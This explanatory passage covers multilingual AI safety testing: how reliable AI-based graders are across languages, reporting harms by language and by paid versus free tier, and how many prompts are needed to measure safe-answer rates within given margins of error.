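Many tests save money by using one AI model to grade another, but the grader can be less reliable in some languages than in others. In joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, automated grades differed substantially from experts' judgments in several of the ten languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to check an automated grader in each language before relying on it.

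To cover these harms, a report would also need to give the language and knowledge effects separately. Comparing the free version with the best paid version would show whether poorer users get worse answers.

Such testing takes many prompts. If a model answers safely about 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 independent prompts. For 20 languages and five types of harm, that makes 38,400 prompts, or more than 115,000 judgments if three people rate each answer. A developer could use fewer prompts by accepting wider margins of error, as long as it published those margins. With 40 prompts for each combination of language and type of harm, the margin would be about 9 points either way, still small enough to detect gaps as large as those between English and African languages in the weaker models that *AfriGuard* tested.
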